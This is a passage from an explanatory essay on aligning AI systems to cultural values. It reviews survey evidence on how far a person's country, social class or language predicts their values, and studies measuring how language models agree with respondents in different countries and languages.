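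Across all 40 values, the change was modest. Jackson and Medvedev also measured how far each country's average lay from that of the median country. This distance grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale over the whole period. New countries joining the survey don't explain the increase, which also appears among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In that group, however, the values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change afterwards. The survey's eighth wave should show whether the divergence has stopped.

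Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period. Within Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link within Asia or Africa.

The link between geographic closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means no link. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values diverged globally while converging within regions. The first figure is based on only 11 countries and the second on 52, so some of the growth may reflect which countries took part.

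The spread between countries can also widen while they move in the same direction. From about 2000 to 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The same two populations converged on whether responsibility is an important quality in a child. The share who named it rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

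When a value spreads to some countries before others, the countries diverge first and converge later. Suppose ten countries all rate divorce at 0.2, and then five of them move to 0.8. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3. If the other five follow twenty years later, it falls back to 0. The surveys so far don't show whether a difference is lasting or a delay of this kind, although Pakistan's move towards obedience looks like more than a delay.

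Other studies found more convergence. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s and found a general shift towards traits typical of rich, individualist Western countries, though its size varied between sets of questions. Akaliyski (2019) reports in *United in diversity?* that members of the European Union have also become more similar to one another. There is also evidence that migration makes pairs of countries more alike, though a few pairs can converge while most others drift apart. But forty years of increasing contact did not make values more alike everywhere, and differences grew on some of the most contested subjects.

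### Boundaries that people cross

The anthropologist Fredrik Barth had already rejected the grid model's assumption that a boundary exists only where neighbours differ in his introduction to *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969). He argued that it is "the ethnic boundary that defines the group, not the cultural stuff that it encloses." In his account, people belong to an ethnic group if they identify with it and others treat them as members. They use a few differences, such as dress, speech or standards of honour, as signs of membership and ignore many others. These signs can change without the group disappearing.

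Individuals can also cross the boundary without weakening it. Gunnar Haaland's chapter in the same book describes Fur farmers in western Sudan who acquired cattle, took up the nomadic life of the Baggara Arabs and came to count as Baggara. Harald Eidheim found Sami families on the coast of northern Norway who lived much like their Norwegian neighbours. These families spoke Norwegian in public and Sami at home, but everyone still knew who belonged to which group.

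According to Barth, ethnic boundaries often organise contact instead of preventing it. People who trade or work together use group membership to decide how to treat each other, so regular contact can maintain the distinction between groups. Contact might even make groups less alike. In *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, Flache and Macy showed that a few additional ties between communities can increase polarization if people can dislike those who differ from them and move away from their views. In early models of social influence, ties between distant communities led to consensus, but they showed that this result depends on assuming that influence is always positive.

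Barth's argument is based on case studies of ethnic groups, so it can't show how common such boundaries are among other groups, such as professions or online communities. His two tests of membership can also give different results. For example, the nurse may consider herself German while her colleagues consider her Turkish.

For alignment, his account separates group membership from values, which most cultural targets combine. A developer who learns that the nurse identifies as Turkish does not necessarily know what she thinks about care homes. If her views match those of her German colleagues, she is no less Turkish. Membership helps predict values only where the two coincide, and the developer has to check this for each group and subject.

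### What happens to imported traits

A trait may also change after it crosses a border. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, in *Modernity at Large* (1996), argues that societies often adapt imported traits to their own culture soon after the traits arrive. British colonists brought cricket to India along with Victorian ideas about restraint and fair play. Indian princes later paid for players and grounds, and radio commentators described matches in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. The rules barely changed, but the game took on a different meaning as it became a mass entertainment and a way to express Indian national pride, partly by beating the English.

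Appadurai distinguishes flows of people, media images, technology, money and political ideas, which increasingly take different routes. A country may get its films from one place and its foreign workers from another, so no single centre determines what its culture becomes. He points out that many people fear a powerful neighbour more than the United States. Some Koreans, for example, fear Japan more. Influence from neighbours would fit the regional convergence in the surveys, although the surveys don't show who influenced whom.

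The sociologist Roland Robertson popularised the word "glocalization" for the way global and local culture shape each other. He took it from a Japanese business term, *dochakuka*, which originally meant adapting farming techniques to local conditions. In a 1995 essay, he argues that global and local culture are not opposites, because the idea that every place should have its own distinct culture has itself spread around the world. Countries express their uniqueness in similar ways, with flags, anthems, national dishes and heritage museums. Contact can therefore give people both a reason to emphasise their differences and standard ways to do so.

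Both accounts explain individual cases well but are hard to test. Almost any difference that survives contact could count as local reworking, and neither account includes a way to measure how often imported traits keep their original meaning.

### Convergence, mixing and new divisions

When two populations come into contact, they can converge, mix or form new divisions that cut across countries. The outcome may differ by subject, and each outcome calls for a different kind of alignment target.

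Where two populations' values have converged on a subject, one target can serve both, and the membership rule matters little. By 2020, Canada and Hong Kong could almost have shared a target on teaching children responsibility, but not one on homosexuality. A developer would have to check each subject separately, and again when new data arrive. A target for Hong Kong based on answers from 2000 would have badly underestimated how much its people valued responsibility in 2020.

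When cultures mix, groups remain distinct but adopt and rework traits from elsewhere. The origin of a practice then reveals little about people's values, as with the kebab shops in Cologne. A family in Izmir that decorates a fir tree in December is most likely celebrating the New Year, so a system that took the tree as a sign of Christianity would apply the wrong alignment target. To avoid such mistakes, a developer needs recent data from the group itself, including what a practice means to its members. Questionnaires with fixed answers seldom record this, so the developer would also need interviews or fieldwork.

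New divisions can arise when people choose whom they talk to, and Axelrod expected electronic communication to make that choice easier. He reasoned that people it connected at random would gradually become more alike. But people tend to choose contacts who already resemble them, so they could converge with like-minded people anywhere while losing what they had in common with others. The nurse might come to agree with her forum's members in Brazil and Poland on more subjects, and with the family next door on fewer.

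This was a prediction from 1997, and comparing national averages cannot test it. Suppose everyone in two countries answers 5 on a ten-point scale, and later half of the people in each country answer 2 and the other half 8. Both averages are still 5, so the countries look as similar as before, but each person now disagrees with half of their compatriots and agrees with half of the people in the other country. A national target of 5 would match nobody's answer. The developer would need a separate target for each camp and a way to tell which one a user belongs to, and knowing the user's country would not help with that.

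## How much a person's country says about their values

Aligning an AI to a country's values works badly when people disagree with their compatriots about as much as they do with foreigners. Estimates of country's influence vary widely. In some data, country accounts for about 4% of the differences in individuals' answers, while in others it accounts for most of the differences between the average answers of towns and regions. These results can all be right, because some compare individuals and others compare averages.

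The usual measure is between-group variance, the share of all variation among people that comes from differences between group averages. Suppose that in country A half the people answer a question with 3 and half with 7, while in the equally populous country B half answer 5 and half 9. The national averages are 5 and 7, and the overall average is 6. Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Everyone is 2 points from their own national average, so the variance within countries is 4. Each national average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 1. Country therefore accounts for 20% of the total variance. A developer who knew only that someone lived in country A couldn't tell whether that person would answer 3 or 7.

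### A fifth of the variation in 558 studies

Much of the research on national cultures uses the value dimensions from *Culture's Consequences* (1980), in which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries using a survey of IBM employees. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power as normal, and individualism is how far they prefer to act as individuals rather than as members of a group. Masculinity is Hofstede's name for valuing competition and success above care and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous people get in unclear situations.

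Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, combined the results of 558 studies that had measured these values and grouped them into 32 countries and regions. Differences between these groups accounted for only 16 to 21% of the variation, depending on the dimension, and the other 79 to 84% was within countries. They conclude that researchers should stop using "country" and "culture" as synonyms.

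The researchers then repeated the calculation with other groupings. Among personal attributes, occupation accounted for the most variation. Although it had only seven categories (worker, clerk, professional, middle manager, top manager, student and graduate student), it accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. This isn't very surprising, because Hofstede's questions on power distance are largely about relations with bosses. Occupation also accounted for more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in masculinity (12.8%, compared with 18.5% for country). Age and gender accounted for little of the variation on any dimension.

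Taras and colleagues nevertheless prefer occupation for masculinity too, because its F-statistic was higher (18.3, compared with 6.2 for country). The F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, adjusted for the number of groups. Some adjustment is reasonable, since splitting data into many small groups always picks up some variation by chance. But the adjustment favors groupings with few categories, and a developer who can look up a user's country gains nothing from having seven categories instead of 32, so the share of variation is more useful for that purpose.

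A bigger problem is that the 16 to 21% describes differences among sample averages, not among people. Each data point is the average of one study's sample, such as a group of managers or students, so disagreements within the sample are lost. This should have made country look more important than it is for individuals. Suppose country accounts for 5% of the variance among individuals and every study draws a random sample of 100 people. Averaging divides the other 95 parts of the variance by 100, leaving 0.95, so country would account for 5 / 5.95, or 84%, of the variance among sample averages.

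Taras and colleagues found that country accounted for about a fifth of the variance in samples' average scores, so samples from the same country must have differed by much more than chance would produce. This is probably because the studies recruited different kinds of people in different decades and used eight families of questionnaires. The researchers rescaled the scores to remove differences between questionnaires, but some may remain. Country accounts for a smaller share of the variance between individuals. Hofstede reported 4.2% for his respondents' answers, and a 2005 re-analysis of his data by Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang put it at 1 to 7%.

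The same caution applies to occupation. It accounts for half of the differences in power distance among sample averages, but that doesn't mean a person's job explains half of what they think about hierarchy. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. By that reasoning, the nurse in Cologne might agree with nurses in Izmir about how to treat a senior doctor. This is plausible, but data with only seven broad job categories can't confirm it. The researchers also say that the similarity would not extend to language, food or traditions, and the data don't cover what a daughter owes her mother.

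Finally, Taras and colleagues used latent class analysis, a method for finding the number of groups that best fits the data without first sorting people by country or job. Four groups were enough for individualism, ranging from a poorer, more collectivist group to a richer, more individualist one. The other three dimensions needed seven or eight groups each. When the analysis included the other attributes, country was a statistically significant predictor of group membership only for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. The researchers conclude that the world has far fewer distinct cultures than countries, perhaps eight or even four.

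That conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. The researchers had a separate dataset for each dimension, so they could not check whether the people in one individualism group also belonged together on power distance. A group on a single dimension is little more than a band of scores, like "low" or "fairly high". If the bands on different dimensions don't coincide, four groups on one dimension and seven on each of the other three could combine into as many as 1,372 profiles. Grouping people by many answers at once requires the same people to have answered all the questions.

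### Wealth and freedom are national figures

Taras and colleagues also grouped the samples by conditions in society, including economic freedom, corruption, crime, income inequality and long-term unemployment. Nearly all of these separated the samples by values better than country did, as measured by the F-statistic. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each accounted for close to half of the variation in power distance. The researchers therefore suggest comparing free with oppressed societies, or rich with poor ones, instead of comparing nations.

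However, these indicators are facts about countries. The researchers took them from bodies such as the World Bank and Freedom House and assigned them to each sample by country and decade. A sample of Brazilian clerks from the 1990s received the same figures as every other Brazilian sample from that decade. Grouping samples by national wealth therefore combines whole country-decades and can't separate rich Brazilians from poor ones.

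National wealth can therefore never account for more of the variation than country and decade do together in the same data. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have an average individualism score of 2 in the 1980s, when both were poor, and 6 in the 2000s, when both were rich. Grouping these four averages by country explains none of the variation, because each country averages 4 across the two decades. Grouping them by wealth explains all of it, but so does grouping them by country and decade together.

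Taras and colleagues pooled each country's samples across decades, so their country grouping missed such changes. For lack of data, they also merged some countries, treating all Arab countries as one unit and the former Soviet republics as another, although wealth and freedom differ considerably within each group. If economic freedom accounts for nearly half of the variation in power distance, the exact country and decade together would account for at least that much. This supports grouping people by country more than it undermines it, as long as the data are recent.

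To assign targets by national wealth, a developer would first have to look up the user's country, then use a target averaged over all countries of similar wealth. This might help if the country has no good survey, but otherwise it would replace the country's own answers with an average that includes other countries' answers.

Rich and poor people live in every country, so social class groups people across borders. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares class with country, using answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries in the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. It covers 22 subjects, including personal values, trust, and attitudes to homosexuality and violence. For every pair of groups, it estimates how far the two distributions of answers overlap. An overlap of 100% means that the two groups give each answer equally often.

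| Groups compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Countries | 84% |
| Religious denominations | about 90% |
| Income groups | 96% |
| Education groups | 96% |
| Age groups | 96% |
| Men and women | 97% |

Two countries thus differ more, on average, than two income groups do, the opposite of what Taras and colleagues would predict. But respondents rated their income relative to others in their own country, so a well-off Rwandan and a well-off German could be in the same group with very different incomes. The comparison is fairly good evidence that relative income and schooling are worse than country for grouping people by values, but it didn't test occupation, the personal attribute that performed best in the earlier study.

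Overlap also varied widely by subject around the 84% average. It was lowest on personal and sexual matters such as abortion and homosexuality. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable these are, the average rating was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands, and the least similar pair of countries overlapped by only 6%. A national target could be a decent guide on these subjects in some countries but nearly useless on questions such as whether a person wants an exciting life.

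### What averaging reveals and removes

In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that low percentages for individuals are the wrong measure of national culture. Culture is by definition collective, they say, so studying differences between individuals contradicts the concept. In what they call the "miracle of aggregation", averaging many people's answers removes random noise and arbitrary personal variation and leaves the nation's central tendency. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards the nation's centre, with subcultures moving in limited orbits around it.

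Their evidence also comes from the World Values Survey. When they averaged people's answers by town or region, nations captured most of the remaining variation. They also plotted groups within five large countries, and the groups clustered by nation. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and other social groupings added a negligible amount to what nation already explained.

This seems to contradict the finding that four fifths of the variation among sample averages lies within countries, but both studies may be correct about their own data because they averaged different kinds of groups. A town contains clerks, managers, students and pensioners, so the differences between them largely cancel out in its average. Many of the samples that Taras and colleagues collected contained only one kind of person, such as students, and averaging them doesn't cancel out whatever makes that group unusual.

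The result about towns reflects more than the stability of large averages. Any large group has a stable average, but arbitrary groups, such as people born on a Tuesday and people born on a Wednesday, would have the same one. National averages differ from one another, and each resembles the averages of towns in that country. Something about living in a country, perhaps its schools, laws, media or history, seems to shift the whole distribution of answers.

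But averaging removes real disagreement along with noise. The nurse's opinion about care homes may be "arbitrary variation" in a study of Germany, but she wants the system to take it into account. Even if Akaliyski and colleagues are right that the average Muslim in a country is closer to that country's average than to the average Muslim abroad, that would reveal little about any particular Muslim. Taras and colleagues accept national averages for studies of nations, such as research on economic output. The equivalent in alignment would be a system that must give everyone in a country the same answer, for example on a ministry's website, rather than one that talks to one person at a time.

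### Cultural distance between populations

Researchers who want one number for the difference between two populations can use the cultural fixation index, or CFst. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues developed it by adapting a measure from population genetics. As *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes, they calculated it from the World Values Survey waves of 2005 and 2010. The formula is the familiar share of variance, applied to many cultural traits:

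CFst = variance between the populations / total variance

A CFst of 0 means that the populations have the same averages, and 1 means that all the variation is between populations and none is within them. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement, and the samples are equally large. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's share is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.01, and CFst is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. The split would have to be about 66% to 34% for a CFst of 0.10, and about 72% to 28% for 0.20.

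*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues compared countries and found that 10% to 20% of the cultural variation was between them. When they compared groups within a country, the figure was up to 12%. So even in the comparison of countries, at least 80% of the variation was among people in the same country.

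Handley and Mathew's own research shows that norms can differ between ethnic groups within a single country. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups of herders in northern Kenya about 49 norms, on subjects such as family life, crime and cattle raids. Cultural difference, measured by CFst, ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but was at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group. They also described situations in which someone could help a stranger, and asked whether that person should. Under their statistical model, an increase in CFst from 0.05 to 0.15 between the helper's and the stranger's groups nearly halved the chance that a respondent would endorse helping.

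By this measure, some ethnic groups in Kenya are about as far apart as many pairs of countries. The comparison is rough, because Handley and Mathew chose norms that matter to herders, while the World Values Survey contains general questions. But a Kenyan average would combine these groups, and a user's location in Kenya would not reveal which norms they grew up with.

### Recognising a country from many answers

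Even if most variation lies within countries, software can tell very well from a person's answers where the person lives. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, used the World Values Survey's sixth wave to train classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort cases into categories. Each classifier used up to 189 questions to tell respondents in the United States from those in one other country. The two countries had equal numbers of respondents, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers trained each classifier on three quarters of the respondents and tested it on the rest.

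The classifiers were right 95.5% of the time on average across the 59 comparisons, and 89.8% of the time in the hardest one. Respondents in China were easier to recognise than most, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

Liew and colleagues treat classifier accuracy as another measure of cultural distance, since people from similar countries should be harder to tell apart. Accuracy agreed fairly well with CFst, with a correlation of 0.76 for distances from the United States and 0.63 for distances from China. Unlike CFst, a classifier shows which questions separate two countries most. In just over half of the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question was about signing petitions. In about 70% of those with China, it was about belief in God, the importance of religion or attendance at services. By this measure, China is closer to Spain and Sweden than to Malaysia.

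Low religiosity is only one part of a culture, so a developer who assumed from it that Chinese and Swedish users want similar advice about their parents would probably be wrong. The classifiers relied heavily on a few questions with very large differences between countries. Some of the useful questions also concern practices rather than values. For example, whether someone has signed a petition depends partly on whether anyone has asked them to.

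Liew and colleagues' classifiers were much less accurate when they used only ten questions about personal values, such as the importance of wealth, adventure or tradition. They distinguished Americans from Japanese people 73% of the time, Americans from Chinese people 75% of the time, and Japanese from Chinese people 82% of the time. Japanese and Chinese people were easier to tell apart than either group was from Americans, which is a reason not to treat East Asia as one culture.

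Errors in the data can also make the classifiers look better than they are. If one country's data has no answers to a question, a classifier can recognise the country from that gap alone. Liew and colleagues excluded questions with more than 30% of a country's data missing, but they warn that such errors can be laborious to find. Accuracy reached 100%, after rounding, in at least one of the comparisons with China, which might be a sign of this problem.

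### Why the two directions differ

A person's country can explain little about their answer to any one question, while their answers to many questions together can reveal their country. Suppose, in a simplified example with hypothetical numbers, that two countries are equally large and that answers to every question follow a bell curve in each. Suppose also that country explains 5% of the variance in each answer, and that a person's answers to different questions are independent within each country.

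Let d be the gap between two countries' average answers, measured in standard deviations of the answers within a country. The variance between the countries is then d²/4 and the variance within them is 1, so country accounts for (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) of the total variance. If that share is 5%, d is about 0.46 and the two countries' distributions of answers overlap by about 82%, close to the average of 84% that Hanel and colleagues found for real countries.

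One way to guess which of two countries a person comes from is to pick the one whose average is closer to their answer. Adding up the evidence from several answers makes the guess more accurate, because the gap between the countries grows in proportion to the number of answers, n, while the random variation grows only with √n. The chance of a correct guess is Φ(d√n / 2), where d is the gap between the two countries' averages on a single question, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

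| Number of answers known | Correct guesses about the country |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The result for ten answers is within the range Liew and colleagues found with ten values questions. Real answers are not independent (people who believe in God also tend to attend services, for instance), so 50 real answers contain less information than 50 in the example. But some real questions separate countries far more than those in the example do.

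The reverse task is to predict a person's answers from their country. For each question, a developer guesses whether the person's answer lies above or below the midpoint between the two national averages. The best guess is the side that the person's national average is on, and it is right 59% of the time. More questions don't improve this accuracy, because country is an equally weak clue to each answer. Over 50 questions, the developer would get about 30 right, compared with 25 by tossing a coin. Someone who saw the person's 50 answers, however, would identify the country 95% of the time.

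Cultural alignment needs this second direction, because a developer usually starts with a user's country, or a guess at it, and wants to know what the user values. High accuracy at recognising countries is therefore a poor argument for national targets. It shows that countries differ systematically, as Akaliyski and colleagues rightly say, but not that the difference is large for any one person and question. Besides, a system that already had 50 of a user's answers wouldn't need to work out the country, because it could use them directly.

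A person's country is a weak clue to their values, but it can still be worth using. Being right 59% of the time instead of 50% adds up over millions of conversations, and on subjects like abortion the gap between some countries is far larger than in the example. The main danger is overconfidence. A system that treats the national average as the user's own opinion would be wrong about 41% of the time in the example, and it wouldn't know unless the user objected.

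### Country and models' agreement with individuals

Research on language models has mostly compared them with national averages, so it could not show how much agreement varies among people in the same country. In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues published a comparison with individuals, using European Social Survey answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times in English. After dropping eight questions that some models would not answer, they scored how well each model's most common answers agreed with each respondent's.

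Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict these alignment scores from the person's country, from 15 social attributes such as education, income, occupation and religion, or from both. They fitted each prediction on nine tenths of the respondents and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22% for the other eight models. This was about as much as all 15 social attributes explained together, or more. The models agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria. The gap between these two countries was 0.09, while the widest gap between groups defined by a single social attribute was 0.05, between religious denominations.

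These percentages are higher than the 1 to 7% for Hofstede's data, but they describe alignment scores, which measure how far a person's answers are from a model's but not in which direction. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, respondents who answer 1 and 5 get the same score, even though their answers are at opposite ends of the scale. Each score also averages several dozen answers, which removes some individual variation, as averaging across people does. Country could therefore explain 20% of the variation in scores but much less of the variation in answers to a typical question.

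One objection is that countries might differ only because their populations do. If Swedes are richer, better educated and less religious than Bulgarians, and models agree more with such people everywhere, then these attributes could explain the difference between the two countries. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of people on the measured attributes. They gave more weight to people whose combination of attributes was rare in their country but common in the whole sample, and less weight in the reverse case. If the mix explained the differences between countries, reweighting should largely remove them.

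The differences between countries hardly changed. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The largest relative reduction was about 15%, for Mistral Large. This is good evidence that country carries information beyond the 15 attributes, but it doesn't show what that information is. The remaining differences could come from national politics and media, history, attributes the survey did not record, or the language in which people answered.

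The social attributes explained some of the variation in scores that country did not. Together, country and the social attributes explained between 27.8% of the variation, for DeepSeek V4, and 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't fit well with Akaliyski and colleagues' claim that social groupings add a negligible amount once nation is known, although they were explaining people's values rather than people's agreement with a model. If the nurse's developer knew her country, religion, education and job, it could predict her agreement with a model better than from her country alone, but still not very well, because more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

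Wightman and colleagues also compared a prediction that adds up the separate effects of each attribute with one that lets the effect of one attribute depend on another. The second was only slightly better for most models. Being religious or highly educated therefore seems to shift a person's agreement with a model similarly across Europe. If this also holds for values themselves, a developer could start from a national average and apply the same adjustments for each attribute in every country, instead of building a separate target for each combination, such as Muslim nurses in Germany.

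How much country matters also depends on what counts as a value. The survey measures abstract personal values with 21 questions that describe an imaginary person, such as someone who cares about tradition, and ask respondents how similar they are to that person. Other questions cover public issues, such as European unification, income differences, climate change and adoption by same-sex couples. When Wightman and colleagues used only the abstract questions, country explained much less for most models, both overall and relative to the social attributes. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained far more than the social attributes did.

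They suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media landscape. Two people can care equally about fairness but apply it to different policies because they have followed different national debates. A national target therefore seems more useful for questions about public controversies than for help with personal decisions. The nurse's question about her mother is mostly about a personal decision, but her options also depend on German care insurance and the price of a place in a care home, so the system still needs her country of residence.

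## Language as a stand-in for culture

A developer may never learn which country a user lives in, but the user's first message reveals a language. Language can stand in for culture in two ways. During training, a developer can use it as a label, treating everyone who speaks Arabic, for example, as one cultural group and training a model on that group's answers. When someone uses the system, the language of their message can signal which values to apply. Language can affect the model's answers even if nobody intended it to, because a model may give different advice in German than in Turkish.

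### Language as a label for training data

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) built models for nine cultures and named each after a language. They had GPT-4 reword 50 questions from the World Values Survey, then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the reworded questions and people's answers. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the "English" answer was to disagree and the "Arabic" answer was to agree strongly.

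All the training text was in English, so "Arabic" was only a name for the average of answers from Jordan and Iraq. For Spanish, the researchers averaged answers from Mexico and Argentina. Moroccans and Spaniards had no influence on the models that were supposed to represent them.

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) generated training data from simulated conversations. A language model played Lily, an English speaker, who discussed survey questions with characters such as Abdul, from "Arabic" culture, and Javier, from "Spanish" culture. The researchers then extracted opinions from these conversations, such as "the Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". A model trained on such statements might advise any Arabic speaker to put a parent's wishes first.

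There are reasons to use language this way. CultureLLM points out that the boundaries of cultures are unclear, so any label will be imperfect. Both papers count language as one part of culture, along with things like customs and norms. Test data are also available by language. CultureLLM used 59 public test sets in nine languages, on tasks such as recognising hate speech and spam.

But unclear boundaries are no reason to group people by language rather than by country or religion, and language can be part of a culture without being a good guide to the rest of it. The available test data are a practical reason to use language, though they also limit what the tests can show. Testing a model on offensive Arabic posts can show whether it recognises insults, but not whether an average of Jordan and Iraq misrepresents either country. So the fact that CultureLLM's models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on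 these tests is little evidence that language was the right way to group people.

### Merging and splitting groups

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, group people by country and ask all their questions in English. They object to using language as a stand-in for culture because many cultures can share one language and one culture can use several, as in the Nordic countries. A developer who defines groups by language can therefore merge groups with different values or split a group that belongs together.

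| Language | Groups a developer might merge | Group a developer might split |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans | Egyptians, some of whom write online in English |
| English | Americans, Kenyans and Nigerians | Singaporeans, who also use Chinese and Malay |
| Turkish | People in Turkey and people of Turkish origin in Germany | Families in Cologne in which the parents write in Turkish and the children in German |

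Treating English speakers as one cultural group is a serious error. When Xu and colleagues compared survey answers from 18 countries, they found two clusters. One contained the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, together with Germany and the Netherlands. The other contained Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where English is an official language, along with countries such as China, Bolivia and Ukraine. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* gives Nigeria 1.94 on its five-point scale of individualism, the United States 3.52 and Germany 3.38. An AI aligned to the American score would therefore be 1.58 points off for the average Nigerian who writes in English, but only 0.14 points off for the average German.

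Merging Arabic speakers into one group may do less harm, at least in some countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that survey answers in Egypt, Jordan and Libya were very similar. One target could approximate the majority in all three fairly well, but their similarity doesn't show that it would suit Morocco. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* avoids the problem by comparing models with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco separately, even though the interviews in all three were in Arabic.

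Both errors occur with Turkish speakers in Germany. A Turkish target built by CultureLLM's method would describe people in Turkey, so it would merge the nurse with people who never left. If she switched to German, she would get a target based on a population in which people like her are a small minority. Neither target describes people of Turkish origin in Germany, and the surveys probably include too few of them to build one that does.

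Xu and colleagues also object that a model's skill varies between languages. In their preliminary tests, Meta's Llama 3 matched Chinese survey answers less well when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English. They suspect this was because the model was worse at Chinese rather than because it lacked knowledge of Chinese culture. A low score in a user's own language may therefore come from the model misreading the question.

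### Egypt and the United States

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) provides some of the best-known early evidence. The researchers matched 303 survey respondents in Egypt with 303 in the United States who had the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They told four models to answer 30 questions as each person would, once in Arabic and once in English. A score of 100 would mean a model always gave the person's real answer, and near misses earned partial credit. The researchers left out questions on which two matched people had given the same answer.

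| Model | Agreement with Egyptians, English → Arabic | Agreement with Americans, English → Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 → 50.2 | 66.0 → 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 → 49.5 | 54.6 → 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 → 44.7 | 63.9 → 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 → 46.7 | 53.2 → 57.8 |

Switching to Arabic prompts made GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, a model with extra training in Arabic, agree more with Egyptians and less with Americans, as one would expect if Arabic prompts draw on Egyptian values. LLaMA-2-Chat, which learned mostly from English text, agreed less with both groups. mT0-XXL agreed more with both, but its agreement with Americans rose more, so its gain with Egyptians is poor evidence of specifically Egyptian values. The effect was also small. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 agreed with Egyptians about 16 points less than it agreed with Americans in English.

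AlKhamissi and colleagues studied models that are now several generations old, but their assumption that a language can stand in for its dominant culture is still common. They acknowledged that this assumption gives French from France more weight than French from Senegal, and suggested that prompts in local dialects could help.

The researchers used Modern Standard Arabic for their Arabic prompts. Arabic speakers share this formal variety across countries, but Egyptians don't use it in everyday conversation. The researchers expected Egyptian Arabic to bring a model closer to Egyptians if it had seen enough of the dialect in training, but they didn't test this. A message in Egyptian Arabic is also a much better clue to where its writer comes from, since one in the standard variety could come from any Arab country. Dialect still wouldn't reliably separate a working-class man in Aswan from a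 wealthy woman in Cairo.

### When models get better at a language

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, examined whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The test worked as follows:

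1. Ask the model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, in one of the four languages and without naming a country.
2. Have another model class each imagined reply as for or against, and calculate the share in favour.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the model's ordering of all the topics by popularity and the population's, so that a perfect match scores 1.

The highest scores were only about 0.4. To explain the differences between scores, the researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

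alignment = a + 0.62 × consistency + b × language skill

Here *a* is a baseline for each model, and language skill is the model's average score on standard tests in that language. Consistency is how closely a model's answers correlate when it is asked about the same topics again. The researchers estimated *b*, the link between skill and alignment, separately for each language and model family.

For Gemma, b was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it was 0.11 in English, 0.09 in Portuguese, 0.01 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, though the Portuguese and Danish figures were too small to distinguish from zero. Better Dutch therefore went with slightly worse cultural alignment. Each of these estimates comes from only three models, so something else that OpenAI changed between releases could explain the decline. But the results still show that skill in a language doesn't guarantee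 alignment with its speakers.

Rystrøm and colleagues also compared each model with American values and with those of the countries where people speak the language natively. Five of the six models were closer to American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch should have been the easy cases, since most speakers of each live in one country. Even when a language identifies a user's country almost perfectly, a model may still not reflect that country's values.

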